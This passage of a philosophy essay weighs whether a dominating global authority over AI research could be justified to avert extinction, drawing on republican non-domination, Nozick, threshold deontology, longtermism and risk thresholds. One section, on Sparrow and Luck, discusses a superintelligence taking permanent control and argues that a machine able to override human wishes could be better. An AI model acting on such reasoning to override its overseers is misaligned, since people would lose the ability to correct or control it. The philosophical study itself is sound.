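|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | A few companies | Whether to keep a project secret | Courts review every fine | Two years |
| Power to shut down any data centre | Owners, and everyone who relies on their services | Running or using online services | None | Permanent |
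| Surveillance of everyone, with power to detain | Everyone | Speaking, meeting and travelling | None | Permanent |

The reporting duty hardly dominates anyone, and ordinary benefits could justify it without appeal to catastrophe. The shutdown power is much more serious. Data centres also run banks, hospitals and shops, so people who have never heard of AI training would depend on the goodwill of whoever held that power. Surveillance is the most serious because it affects nearly every basic liberty. Watching people does not by itself meet Pettit's definition of interference, but watchers who can also detain people have power over whatever they see. They would dominate people even if the cameras were secret. Pettit argues that someone who learns afterwards that another person had this kind of power over them was less free at the time.

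A sliding-scale threshold needs to turn all this into one quantity. Let d be the wrong of dominating one person, expressed as a fraction of the wrong of killing one, and let N be the number of people alive. If the authority dominates everybody, the total wrong is d × N. Suppose that extinction is certain without the authority and that the authority is certain to prevent it, so that it saves N lives. The rule that the lives saved must exceed m times the wrong then becomes:

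N > m × d × N, which simplifies to d < 1/m.

The size of the population cancels out. If m is 100, officials may set up the authority only if dominating a person is less than a hundredth as serious as killing one. The reporting duty clearly meets this condition. For the other policies, a rough test is whether people would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of death to escape the power. Few would do so to avoid filing reports, but many people have run greater risks to escape slavery. The test measures how much people mind the power, which may not match how wrong it is to impose it. Still, it shows that on a sliding scale even certain extinction need not justify every form of control. A fixed threshold would set no such limit, because when everyone is in danger, the number of people at risk exceeds any threshold its defenders have proposed.

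The value of d also depends on whether Pettit's critics are right that only the likelihood of interference matters, an objection that *Freedom and Domination* (2024) also reports. If they are, d is close to zero for an authority that will almost certainly behave well, but if Pettit is right, good intentions cannot bring d to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination says that republicans such as Frank Lovett go further and deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all. A supporter who wants an easier threshold would then have to put outside checks on the authority rather than just hire better people.

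### Where a right runs out

A catastrophe can also change what people may do without overriding anybody's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a man who owns one of several water holes in a desert. If all the others dry up, he may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though he isn't at fault. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

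Nozick denies that a disaster overrides a property right in these cases. On his theory, a person can acquire something unowned only if this leaves others no worse off than if they could still use it freely. This condition, which he adapts from John Locke, continues to limit the property right after the acquisition. So the owner's right never included charging any price he liked once the other water holes dried up. Nozick thinks that an overridden right leaves a trace, and he finds no such trace here. He admits that his condition may give the same results as a rule about catastrophes, but he prefers a limit that comes from the theory of property itself to an exception added from outside.

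The limit depends on whether an owner makes other people worse off, not on how desperate they are. Nozick says that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Other people need the drug as badly as the travellers need water, but the researcher has not made them worse off by using chemicals they could also obtain.

A company's right to use its own computers as it likes might be limited in the same way. If so, the company never had a right to carry out a training run that would endanger everyone's lives. Banning the run would not override any right, so nobody would need to show that the lives at stake exceed some threshold. This extends Nozick's argument, which was about taking resources, not imposing danger.

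In an earlier chapter, Nozick says that people may protect themselves by forbidding acts that only might harm others, provided that they compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. He defends this as a right to forbid on condition of paying, against the objection that people either have a right to forbid the act, and owe nothing, or have no such right, and should not forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of his for why people may sometimes forbid an act instead of letting others do it and pay afterwards. If anyone could break another person's arm for a fee, many people would live in fear of it but never be compensated, because nobody would break their arms. Fear of extinction is an extreme case of the same problem, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

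These arguments justify restricting developers, but not ruling everybody. The thirsty travellers' right to drink at a fair price does not make them the owner's masters. People who have never trained a dangerous system have done nothing to end their own right not to have a master. The authority could not override that right by compensating them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists killing, maiming and lifetime enslavement as wrongs that Nozick thinks nobody can compensate, so his theory forbids them without consent. Having a permanent master is much closer to lifetime enslavement than to losing a training run.

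The boundary between the two groups is less secure than it looks. Under Nozick's theory, a protection agency has no grounds to suppress outsiders whose methods are as safe as its own, but the encyclopedia entry points out that the agency may know they are safe only because it monitors them. If dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, the authority would have to monitor everyone to learn who was safe, and restricting developers would become hard to distinguish from ruling the whole population. Nozick's agency also becomes a monopoly that no competitor can restrain, and the entry notes that he never mentions political or constitutional checks on it. A republican would say that justifying the agency's work does not justify the power it ends up with.

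### Survival as a precondition of freedom

Supporters of the authority may say that non-domination itself requires it. Only living people can be free, so anyone who values freedom should put humanity's survival first.

But extinction would also end domination completely, since nobody would be left to dominate. Hardly anyone thinks this counts in favour of extinction, which suggests that the absence of domination isn't all that matters and that extinction is bad for other reasons, such as the lives it would cut short and everything people would have done with them.

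The supporter does better by treating non-domination as a goal, something that as many people as possible should enjoy. Extinction would then be a disaster for freedom because it would leave no free people. But a permanent authority that dominated everyone would also leave none, at least if being free is all-or-nothing. Survival under it would preserve some freedom only if its domination were partial or eventually ended. If non-domination is instead a constraint, the argument fails because a ban on dominating people does not by itself require anyone to keep them alive, just as a ban on lying is not a reason to keep people alive so that others can tell them the truth.

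A defender of the authority could also appeal to freedom by arguing that the danger from AI is already a form of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination describes an example by Andreas Schmidt in which two equally skilled gunslingers can each kill the other. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. Two states that could destroy each other with AI would be in a similar position, and everybody else would be an unarmed bystander. But this argument doesn't cover accidents, because a company that killed everyone by mistake would not be interfering with their choices at will, any more than a storm would.

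Theorists also disagree about whether the race itself can dominate its competitors. The same entry reports William Clare Roberts's reading of Karl Marx, on which market forces dominate producers because anyone who does not maximise profit goes out of business. A careful AI company that falls behind a reckless one may feel much the same pressure. Pettit and Lovett reject this kind of domination because they think being dominated means having a master, and a race is not an agent. On their account, anyone who cites the race or the risk of accidents in favour of the authority has to appeal to deaths and lost welfare, and then needs a threshold at which these outweigh the ban on domination.

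### A friendly superintelligence

Non-domination can also be a reason to fear AI that never harms anyone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in their choices, and they could not control whether it did. So they should not want one to exist.

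Sparrow considers whether the machine could avoid dominating people by asking them what they want and listening to the answer. He thinks not, because the last check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and he doubts people could overthrow a superintelligence. He also considers designing the machine so that it never wants to act against human interests. He doubts anyone could do this reliably, and he says people would still be unfree if the machine could harm them should it ever want to.

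If he is right, the usual reasoning about AI risk needs to change. Most air passengers accept a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. Luck imagines a flight on which the best possible outcome is a hijacking that ends after a few traumatic days, and says nobody would need to know the odds before refusing to board.

Luck replies by applying Sparrow's argument to God. God would have more power than any machine, and people would be even less able to remove him or meet him as an equal. So anyone the argument convinces should also hope that God does not exist. People who want God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. In Luck's view, people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while something still has the power to stop them when it is right to do so.

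Luck illustrates this with two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to live in endless luxury, becomes corrupt and decides to attack every other civilisation in the galaxy that might threaten it. In one, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. He thinks the second is plainly better, although the machine dominates people in it. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children, because removing their power to do so would deprive children of care and intimacy. She concludes that parents should use the least dominating arrangement that still allows good care.

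The comparison with God will not persuade a republican who is content for God not to exist. It also relies on God being perfectly good by definition, which no machine is, and Luck admits that he is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. His example of terrorists whom others may have to dominate to prevent an atrocity shows less than he thinks, because police who answer to courts and voters can stop terrorists without dominating them in Pettit's sense. The story of the corrupt civilisation is harder to answer, since the people in control of every human check would want the attack.

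Another reply to Sparrow is that software has no will and so cannot be anyone's master. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could therefore reduce domination, provided that citizens can challenge the people who control the algorithm. That may hold for a program that scores loan applications, but it is unlikely to hold for a superintelligence, since Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably achieves its goals in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings.

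None of this is quite a threshold argument. Luck thinks domination by the right kind of agent is not wrong at all, so there is no wrong for something worse to outweigh. This offers little help to the example authority, whose officials would be human. As Luck notes, Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain his ideal republic.

### Creating one master to prevent another

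If a friendly superintelligence would still be a master, people who value non-domination have a reason to halt the research that might produce one, even if they think extinction is unlikely. But if many companies and states want to continue, halting the research may require a body with power over all of them. Non-domination can then be a reason both to halt the research and to object to the body that enforces the halt.

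A republican has to compare the authority with the superintelligence, even though both would be masters. Pettit distinguishes being under someone's power from the possibility that someone will come to have power over you. That possibility should worry you only to the extent that it is probable. The authority in the example would be an actual master from the day it opened, while the superintelligence is only a possible one. But the superintelligence's power might cover every part of life, and the authority's would begin with one industry.

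Someone who treats non-domination as a goal can weigh domination by a central authority against domination by a superintelligence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that, without the authority, a superintelligence will take complete and permanent control. If that control would be more than five times as bad as life under the authority, the authority is the better choice. Someone who treats non-domination as a constraint can't justify the authority this way, just as they can't justify murdering one person to prevent several murders. They would need either a threshold of harm above which the constraint gives way, or a way to halt the research without creating a master. Republican theory offers such a way by giving the power to a body that the people under it can challenge and replace. The two sides may really disagree about a practical question, which is whether such a body could act quickly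 and firmly enough.

### Power that nobody could ever remove

A permanent authority is worse than a very long temporary one, because people could never remove it, even if the danger turned out to be small or the officials became cruel. It would also have power over more people, since everyone born later would be subject to it.

Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Everyone could survive a catastrophe of the second kind. His examples include a repressive global regime that never falls. Nozick's phrase "catastrophic moral horror" does not mention deaths either. So opponents of the example authority can invoke a catastrophe clause as readily as its supporters. If supporters say that extinction is the horror that justifies breaking the constraint,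 opponents can reply that a worldwide master whom nobody could ever remove is also a horror, and that the authority might become such a master.

The opponents' claim does not cover every permanent authority. One that only licensed large training runs, and otherwise left people to live as they chose, might not destroy much of humanity's potential in Bostrom's sense. That would depend partly on how much good the blocked technology would have done, and partly on whether a future in which people have a master can be desirable at all. A republican may well deny this, but someone who cares only about welfare may accept it. Permanent surveillance of everyone would destroy much of humanity's potential on almost any view.

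If the authority might itself become a catastrophe, the risk of extinction alone no longer settles whether to create it. Both sides then have to compare how bad each disaster would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could recover from it. An authority that people could later abolish would still violate the ban on domination, but it would avoid the disaster of a permanent one.

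## How much extinction weighs against a constraint

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Nearly all deontologists agree that the deaths are a strong reason to prevent it. They disagree much more about whether the loss of later generations can help to justify wronging people who exist. The easiest case to begin with considers only the people now alive, and assumes that they will all die unless officials create the example authority and will all live if officials do.

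### One life at a time

Some deontologists refuse to add up harms across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and that people may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them individually. A million people with mild headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh the complaint of one person who is dying. On this view, nobody can justify breaking a constraint to prevent extinction by arguing that extinction would kill eight billion people.

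Extinction is still the greater harm when the comparison covers only one person. A teacher who has never trained an AI system would die if officials refused to create the authority, and if they created it, she would live under a master who could close down services she relies on. Death would take away every choice the authority could interfere with, along with everything else she has, so she has more reason to object to the refusal than to the authority. The same is true of almost everyone, and it would still be true if only eight people were alive.

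This is why population size cancelled out of the sliding-scale calculation for the authority. Each person appeared on both sides, as a life saved and as someone dominated, so adding people only repeated the same comparison within a single life.

But it is not enough for death to be worse than domination, because that calculation also multiplied the wrong by 100. Whether the multiple should be that large depends on why constraints exist.

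### When the same people pay and benefit

Nozick's defence of constraints relies on some people losing so that others can gain, whereas the example authority would mostly protect the same people it dominates. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* discusses a case from the philosophers Frances Kamm and Johann Frick that suggests this difference matters. A train is about to kill five people. A bystander may divert it towards one woman, whom it will kill. He may not push someone into its path to stop it, even if she would survive with injuries so severe that her life would be barely worth living. Now suppose he must either divert the train towards the woman or push her into its path. It would be absurd to insist that he kill her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody. The objection to using her is much weaker when the alternative is her death.

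The authority's supporters can say the same about the teacher, but she would still have a master, and the overlap is incomplete. People born under the authority are a harder case than people too old to gain much from it. They would never have existed without it, so it is difficult to say that it made them worse off, yet they too would have a master. The overlap is therefore a reason to use a smaller multiple than for torturing one stranger to save others, but not to drop the multiple.

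### Refusing the bargain

Some people would rather die than have a master. If the strength of a complaint depends on how much each person actually minds, one such person could have the strongest complaint, and her objection would defeat everybody else's wish to live. Scanlon avoids this by asking what reasons people in a given position generally have. People generally have more reason to fear death than to fear a body that licenses computing. That answer becomes less secure as the control becomes harsher. If officials could watch and detain anyone they liked, refusing their control even at the risk of death might no longer be eccentric.

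The refuser can object that no one sought her consent. Doctors wrong a patient when they operate against her will, even if the operation saves her life. But the patient's refusal ends only her own life, whereas refusing the authority would end everyone's. The refuser can still reasonably demand that the authority have no more power over her than other people's survival requires. If she will never train a large model, it may need very little power over her.

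She has a better objection if the people offering the bargain are also creating the danger. A gang that demands money for protection from its own members cannot justify the demand by pointing to the danger. AI companies that could prevent extinction by stopping their work cannot justify making everyone else choose between domination and extinction. Each company may answer that its rivals would carry on. That is a reason for governments to restrain all of them, which they might be able to do with laws that courts can review. The bargain justifies the example authority only if extinction is certain without that authority, not merely without some restraint on the companies.

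### A one-point cut in the risk of death

Suppose the authority reduces each person's risk of dying in an extinction by one percentage point, for example from 10 percent to 9 percent. Everyone is certain to have a master, but each person's benefit is only a hundredth as large as before. The table shows how serious the wrong of dominating a person can be, as a fraction of the wrong of killing them, before the authority becomes impermissible.

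| What each person gains | Domination counts as an ordinary harm | The constraint multiplies the wrong by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain survival instead of certain death | Less than 1 | Less than 1/100 |
| A one-point cut in the risk of death | Less than 1/100 | Less than 1/10,000 |

The overlap between the people constrained and the people saved favours a limit somewhere between the two columns.

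*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the risk of dying from cycling 35 miles at about one in a million, which makes a one in 10,000 risk equal to cycling about 3,500 miles. Keen cyclists take that risk for pleasure, and many people would surely take it to be free of a body that could shut down any data centre. So if the constraint keeps its full multiple, a one-point cut in extinction risk justifies only mild forms of control. A fixed threshold would give a different answer, because it depends on the expected number of deaths across the whole population.

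Someone might object to discounting each person's complaint by the probability. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving Alice for certain and holding a lottery to decide which one of a million other people to save. Before the draw, each of the million has only a tiny chance of benefiting, so Alice seems to have by far the strongest claim. After the draw, one person lives and another dies whichever option was chosen, and neither has the stronger claim. Mogensen gives a more striking case, in which a government can either save one identified patient or vaccinate a population and so save millions. He thinks nobody should take seriously a view that always puts the patient first because each vaccinated person gains only a small chance of being saved.

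These cases show that small chances matter when they add up to a near-certainty that some people will be saved. Extinction is different because everyone survives or dies together. If the authority cuts the risk by one percentage point, there is a 99 percent chance that it makes no difference to whether anyone survives. Judging complaints after the event does not turn that small chance into a certain rescue, as it does for the lottery or the vaccine. A person who compares complaints one by one should therefore discount the benefit to a hundredth of its full value whether they judge before or after the event.

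### Future people and the stakes principle

Counting future people could completely change these results. The 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses a figure of one quadrillion future lives, more than 100,000 for every person now alive. Suppose each of those lives counts as much as a present one, and extinction is certain without the authority. If the authority dominated only the present generation, a sliding scale with a multiple of 100 would set no limit on its power. Even if dominating all eight billion people were as bad as killing them, the weighted wrong would equal 800 billion deaths, less than a thousandth of a quadrillion.

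The limit of a hundredth applies again if the authority is permanent, because the quadrillion people would then count on both sides of the calculation, as lives made possible and as people who are dominated. Counting future people this way can justify almost any temporary domination, but it doesn't make permanent domination easier to justify.

But perhaps future lives should not count in this way. Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority. To persuade people who are not consequentialists, they appeal to what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle. According to the 2019 version, when the value at stake is very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", and people ought simply to do whatever is best. A prerogative is a permission to favour your own interests and projects over the general good.

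Their argument for this is mostly about prerogatives. They say that someone in Britain during the Second World War had to live frugally, leave their family and risk their life in ways that morality does not normally demand. This shows that emergencies can require people to give up a lot, but not that they permit people to wrong others. Their main example of a constraint that gives way is Kant's prohibition on lying even to save a friend's life. Few people would defend that prohibition, but lying to a murderer is a much smaller wrong than giving everyone a master.

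The 2021 version is more cautious. Greaves and MacAskill now claim that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, "there are no serious side-constraints" and the prerogatives are comparatively minor. They allow that torture might be wrong however much is at stake. In a footnote, they deny that their view would have justified the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They argue that something close to absolutism is much more plausible for constraints that serious, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

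The later principle therefore cannot by itself override a serious constraint, because it applies only where there is none, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also makes clear. A supporter who uses it to defend the example authority must first show that the ban on domination is not serious or that the authority does not violate it. The republican disputes both claims. The principle may support spending public money on AI safety, or a duty to report large training runs, since neither seriously wrongs anybody. Overriding a serious constraint requires a different principle, such as a catastrophe clause, and an argument for it.

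### Jones in the transmitter room

Mogensen rejects the Stakes Principle even for some cases without constraints. In an example he takes from Scanlon, Jones is trapped by electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think the rescuers should free him however many viewers are watching. Yet the viewers' enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers the total value at stake can be arbitrarily high. If rescuers should still save Jones, or are at least permitted to, then high stakes alone do not determine what people ought to do.

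The obvious reply is that saving Jones produces the better outcome, because no amount of entertainment is worth more than an hour of agony. Mogensen answers with a series of small steps. It would be better to spare many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare even more people a pain slightly milder than that. After enough steps, the people spared are viewers who would otherwise miss a football match. If "better than" carries over from each step to the next, as most philosophers think it must, then sparing enough viewers is better than sparing Jones. Mogensen denies that "ought to choose" carries over in the same way, and the train case is one of his reasons. So on his view, it can be better to leave Jones in pain even though nobody ought to do it.

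This example also applies to the 2021 principle, because leaving Jones where he is would be failing to help him, not breaching a side-constraint. Heikkinen also sees the Stakes Principle as the source of the conflict between longtermism and views that limit adding up benefits across people. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a ban on adding up small benefits would rule out duties that people clearly have. In wartime Britain, one more soldier made hardly any difference to any particular person, yet some people clearly had a duty to fight.

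The Jones example does not support the view that extinction is too trivial to override a constraint, because the people extinction would kill would lose far more than an hour of football. Mogensen himself says that the choice between trivial and serious benefits matters less for longtermism than the fact that people's choices now affect who will exist later.

He illustrates this with Hiroko, who has an infection and will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Suppose blindness makes a life go somewhat less well. Mogensen argues that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but that she plausibly has no obligation to, because the blind child would have a life worth living and could not have had any other. If she faced the same choice repeatedly, she would be permitted to choose the same way each time, however large the total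 difference in value became. If so much future good can fail to create an obligation even when no constraint opposes it, it is hard to see how it could override a constraint.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments must act on climate change, even though most of the harm will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are. This is a strong objection to ignoring future people, but weaker support for a duty to ensure they exist. Floris (2026) offers a middle position, on which people of the distant future already have a moral status as "expected persons", with less stringent rights than people alive now. Such rights could explain why governments should not leave them a ruined climate, and could equally include a right not to be born under a master.

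### How much good anyone has to do

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh challenges the assumption that people have a general duty to make things go as well as possible. She defends a view on which the duty to help others (the duty of beneficence) is limited from the start. People should help often enough, but they have latitude over whom they help and how. Protecting a larger future is then one more worthwhile cause, and the duty to help does not grow with the number of people in that future.

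The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the 2021 principle against her. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning swimmer. It would be indecent for this person to lift the finger without pressing because saving the swimmer would do nothing for music, the cause they happen to support. Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and only the first button pressed will work. Some people may think the person can now choose the arts, but that choice would clearly be indecent if the rescue button would prevent a genocide. Chappell concludes that permissions to favour your own causes give way as the stakes rise. He adds that good people want to act well, not merely do the minimum that duty requires.

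His examples are convincing, but they all involve victims who already exist. If the button would instead create a trillion happy people in the distant future, fewer people would be sure that failing to press it was indecent. Chappell thinks the reasons are alike in both cases. People have a reason not to create a miserable life, for the sake of the person who would live it, so in his view they can also have a reason to create a happy one.

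Neither side of this dispute gives the authority's supporters grounds for overriding the constraint. Chappell points out that the 2021 principle is compatible even with absolutism. David Wiggins, whose account of beneficence Unruh draws on, goes further and holds that beneficence provides no reason to commit an atrocity, not even an outweighed one. If that is right, and if domination is a grave enough wrong, the good of future generations would not count in favor of the authority at all. But the same reasoning seems to imply that saving a million people gives no reason to torture one, which a threshold deontologist can hardly accept.

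### Whom extinction would wrong

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong on a theory like Scanlon's: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological suffering. She accepts only the last two, because only people who exist at some time can object to how others treat them. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, humanity would end without anyone being wronged. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would still be a terrible wrong, but on this account its weight would come entirely from what it did to the people alive at the time.

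In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard consider whether extinction would also wrong people who are already dead. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond what duty requires, reasonably believing that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, those who then fail to promote that good wrong her. Extinction might therefore wrong everyone who suffered to give later generations a better life. The paper replies to Finneron-Burns, who questions whether this creates a duty to prevent extinction. Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, their argument does not clearly favour the example authority. Many of the people who made those sacrifices were trying to free themselves from a master, and handing power to a body that nobody could remove would seem to waste their sacrifices too.

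### How much future there is to save

Someone who gives future lives their full weight still has to ask how many there would be. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human life has value v and humanity has the same probability r of going extinct in each century. If humanity survives this century, the total expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. That is five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 500 centuries' worth if it is 0.2 percent.

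If a century of human life has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century, an authority that cuts this century's risk by f adds f × v/r in expected value. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century of human life if r is 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20 percent. People who expect high risk to continue have less to gain from a single reduction, because humanity would probably go extinct soon afterwards anyway.

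The same model can show how much domination a one-point cut in risk would be worth if there were no constraint. Suppose the authority lasts for one century and makes life during that century worse by some fraction. The benefit and the harm balance when that fraction is about 6 percent if the risk is 20 percent, and about half if the risk is 2 percent. The figures are the same if the authority and its one-point cut both last forever.

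Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is better than the last. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 percent per century and 49,950v when it is 0.2 percent. Growth makes survival more valuable, but it also makes a high continuing risk weaken the case for a single reduction even more.

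Supporters can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then open up a very long future. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Supporters could answer that the authority would itself keep risk low in every later century. In the simple model, cutting a 20 percent risk by nine-tenths in every century would be worth 45 centuries of human life. But Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now will still be reducing risk in the very distant future, and an authority that did last that long would dominate every generation it saved.

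## What happens when the catastrophe is only probable

The example authority would give everyone a master for certain, but its founders could know at most that it made extinction less likely. Estimates of the real risk from AI vary widely, but suppose for now that everyone agrees the probability of extinction is 5 percent without the authority and 4 percent with it. Creating the authority then has a one in a hundred chance of saving everybody.

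### Two thresholds

Officials may be unsure whether an act would break a constraint, or they may be sure that it would but unsure whether the act would avert the disaster. Each kind of uncertainty needs its own threshold.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated uncertainty about whether the constraint applies with a 2006 case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save them only by shooting him. She believes that she may kill someone who is trying to kill others, but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident, and she cannot tell which the skier is doing. She could set a limit on the risk of breaking the constraint. If the limit is 10 percent, she may shoot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10 percent.

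Huemer (2010) explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* why absolutists seem to need a risk threshold. If any chance of breaking a constraint rules out an act, people are permitted to do almost nothing, since almost anything they do might break a promise they have forgotten. If an act is ruled out only when it is certain to break the constraint, the constraint hardly ever applies. A court that must never knowingly punish the innocent would have to acquit everyone or decide how much doubt is acceptable.

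The threshold discussed in earlier sections is a harm threshold, the amount of averted harm that makes it permissible to break a constraint. In the skier case, the marksman knows that shooting will save ten people but not whether it will break the constraint. With the example authority, the domination is certain and only the benefit is in doubt, so whether the authority is permissible depends on the harm threshold.

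A risk threshold would matter for a milder body. Suppose a treaty created an inspection agency that answered to courts but had a 5 percent chance of one day escaping their control. Every government carries some risk of this kind, so a republican who accepted no such risk would have to oppose every government.

### One chance in a hundred of saving eight billion people

Let the harm threshold T be 10 million lives, a number as arbitrary as any other. The expected-deaths rule multiplies the number of people who would die by the risk reduction and compares the result with T. With eight billion people alive, the calculation is:

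8,000,000,000 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 80,000,000

If the authority cut the risk by one in 100, it would avert 80 million expected deaths. This is eight times T, so the rule would permit the authority. If it cut the risk by only one in 10,000, it would avert 800,000 expected deaths, and the rule would forbid it. The threshold is a cut of one in 800, which would avert 10 million expected deaths, equal to T.

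A stricter rule adds a probability floor, so that constraints give way only to catastrophes that are at least 10 percent likely. If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, this rule forbids the authority however many people are at risk. The floor cannot replace T, because a floor alone would permit an authority that barely reduced a 12 percent risk.

| Risk without the authority | Risk with it | Expected deaths averted | Expected-deaths rule | With a 10 percent floor as well |
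|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 80 million | Permits | Forbids |
| 5% | 4.99% | 800,000 | Forbids | Forbids |
| 9.9% | 0% | 792 million | Permits | Forbids |
| 10.1% | 9.9% | 16 million | Permits | Permits |

The last two rows give the best argument against the floor, which forbids an authority that would completely remove a 9.9 percent risk but permits one that would barely change a slightly larger risk.

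The expected-deaths rule has no such jump, and it treats both kinds of doubt the same way. Huemer proposes that if a constraint has finite weight W when an act is certain to break it, it has weight p × W when the probability of breaking it is p. In this example W is 10 million lives. To be justified, the example authority has to avert more than 10 million expected deaths, but the inspection agency, with its 5 percent chance of becoming a master, has to avert only more than 500,000. A risk reduction of one in 10,000, which averts 800,000 expected deaths, would justify the agency but not the authority. So a supporter who expects only a small benefit has a strong reason to accept outside checks.

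The floor's defenders can reply that "80 million expected deaths" is not a possible outcome, since everyone survives or dies together. A government that makes thousands of road junctions safer will save close to the expected number of lives, but the risk of extinction is not spread over thousands of separate cases that average out. They can also say that a catastrophe clause is meant for emergencies. Officials can find a one percent chance of disaster in many places, and a ban on domination that was lifted each time would not protect anyone for long. This is a serious worry, although it is as much about whether officials are honest as about how to respond to a real one percent risk.

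### Risks that add up

Jackson and Smith's case has a second skier, who threatens a different group of ten. Suppose each skier has an 8 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. With a risk threshold of 10 percent, the marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent, so it seems she may not shoot both. Huemer thinks this breaks a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", on which doing two acts is appropriate if each is appropriate whether or not the agent does the other.

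Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply separately to each person whom the act might wrong. Each skier faces only an 8 percent risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier can also end the war by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, which would kill a million innocent people. If the limit is 10 percent per person, he must destroy the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 percent.

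The per-person limit also fails when several risks fall on the same person, as they usually do with governments. Three agencies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping its checks, would leave everyone with a 14 percent chance of having at least one master.

Huemer's argument is about risk thresholds, but a similar problem affects the probability floor. Suppose there are proposals for separate authorities over AI, biology and other threats, whose independent risks of extinction are 5, 4 and 3 percent. No single risk reaches the 10 percent floor, so the rule forbids all three authorities. But the chance that at least one of the threats causes extinction is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97), or 11.5 percent, which is above the floor. The rule would therefore forbid three authorities with limited powers but permit one with all their powers combined, a bizarre result for a rule meant to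 protect people from domination.

Opponents could also exploit a probability threshold by dividing the risks more finely. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. Both commanders ignore any outcome less likely than 0.3 percent. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians inside if it went astray, so he may not fire. Doris's has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.2 percent chance of hitting one with 101, so she ignores both outcomes and fires. In the same way, listing accidents, deliberate attacks and loss of control separately could turn a 12 percent risk from AI into three risks of about 4 percent.

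Officials might try to avoid this by always counting all risks together. Huemer considers a similar proposal for risk thresholds and asks whose acts would count. If everyone's did, each criminal conviction would use up some of the permitted risk of punishing the innocent, and later juries would need ever stronger proof. If only a juror's own past verdicts counted, one juror might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt and another on the same jury 99 percent. Governments would face the same question if one had created an authority for biology and another proposed one for AI.

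The expected-deaths rule also has this problem. Three authorities that each averted four million expected deaths would fall short of T separately but exceed it together. The expected deaths add up correctly, but the threshold stays at 10 million however many wrongs the plan involves. A sliding scale avoids the problem because the required benefit grows with the wrong. If each authority's benefit is less than m times its wrong, the three benefits together are less than m times the three wrongs together. This assumes that the wrongs add up. If having one master already destroys a person's status as free, a second may add little to the wrong, so three authorities could be easier to justify than one.

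### Judging each choice separately

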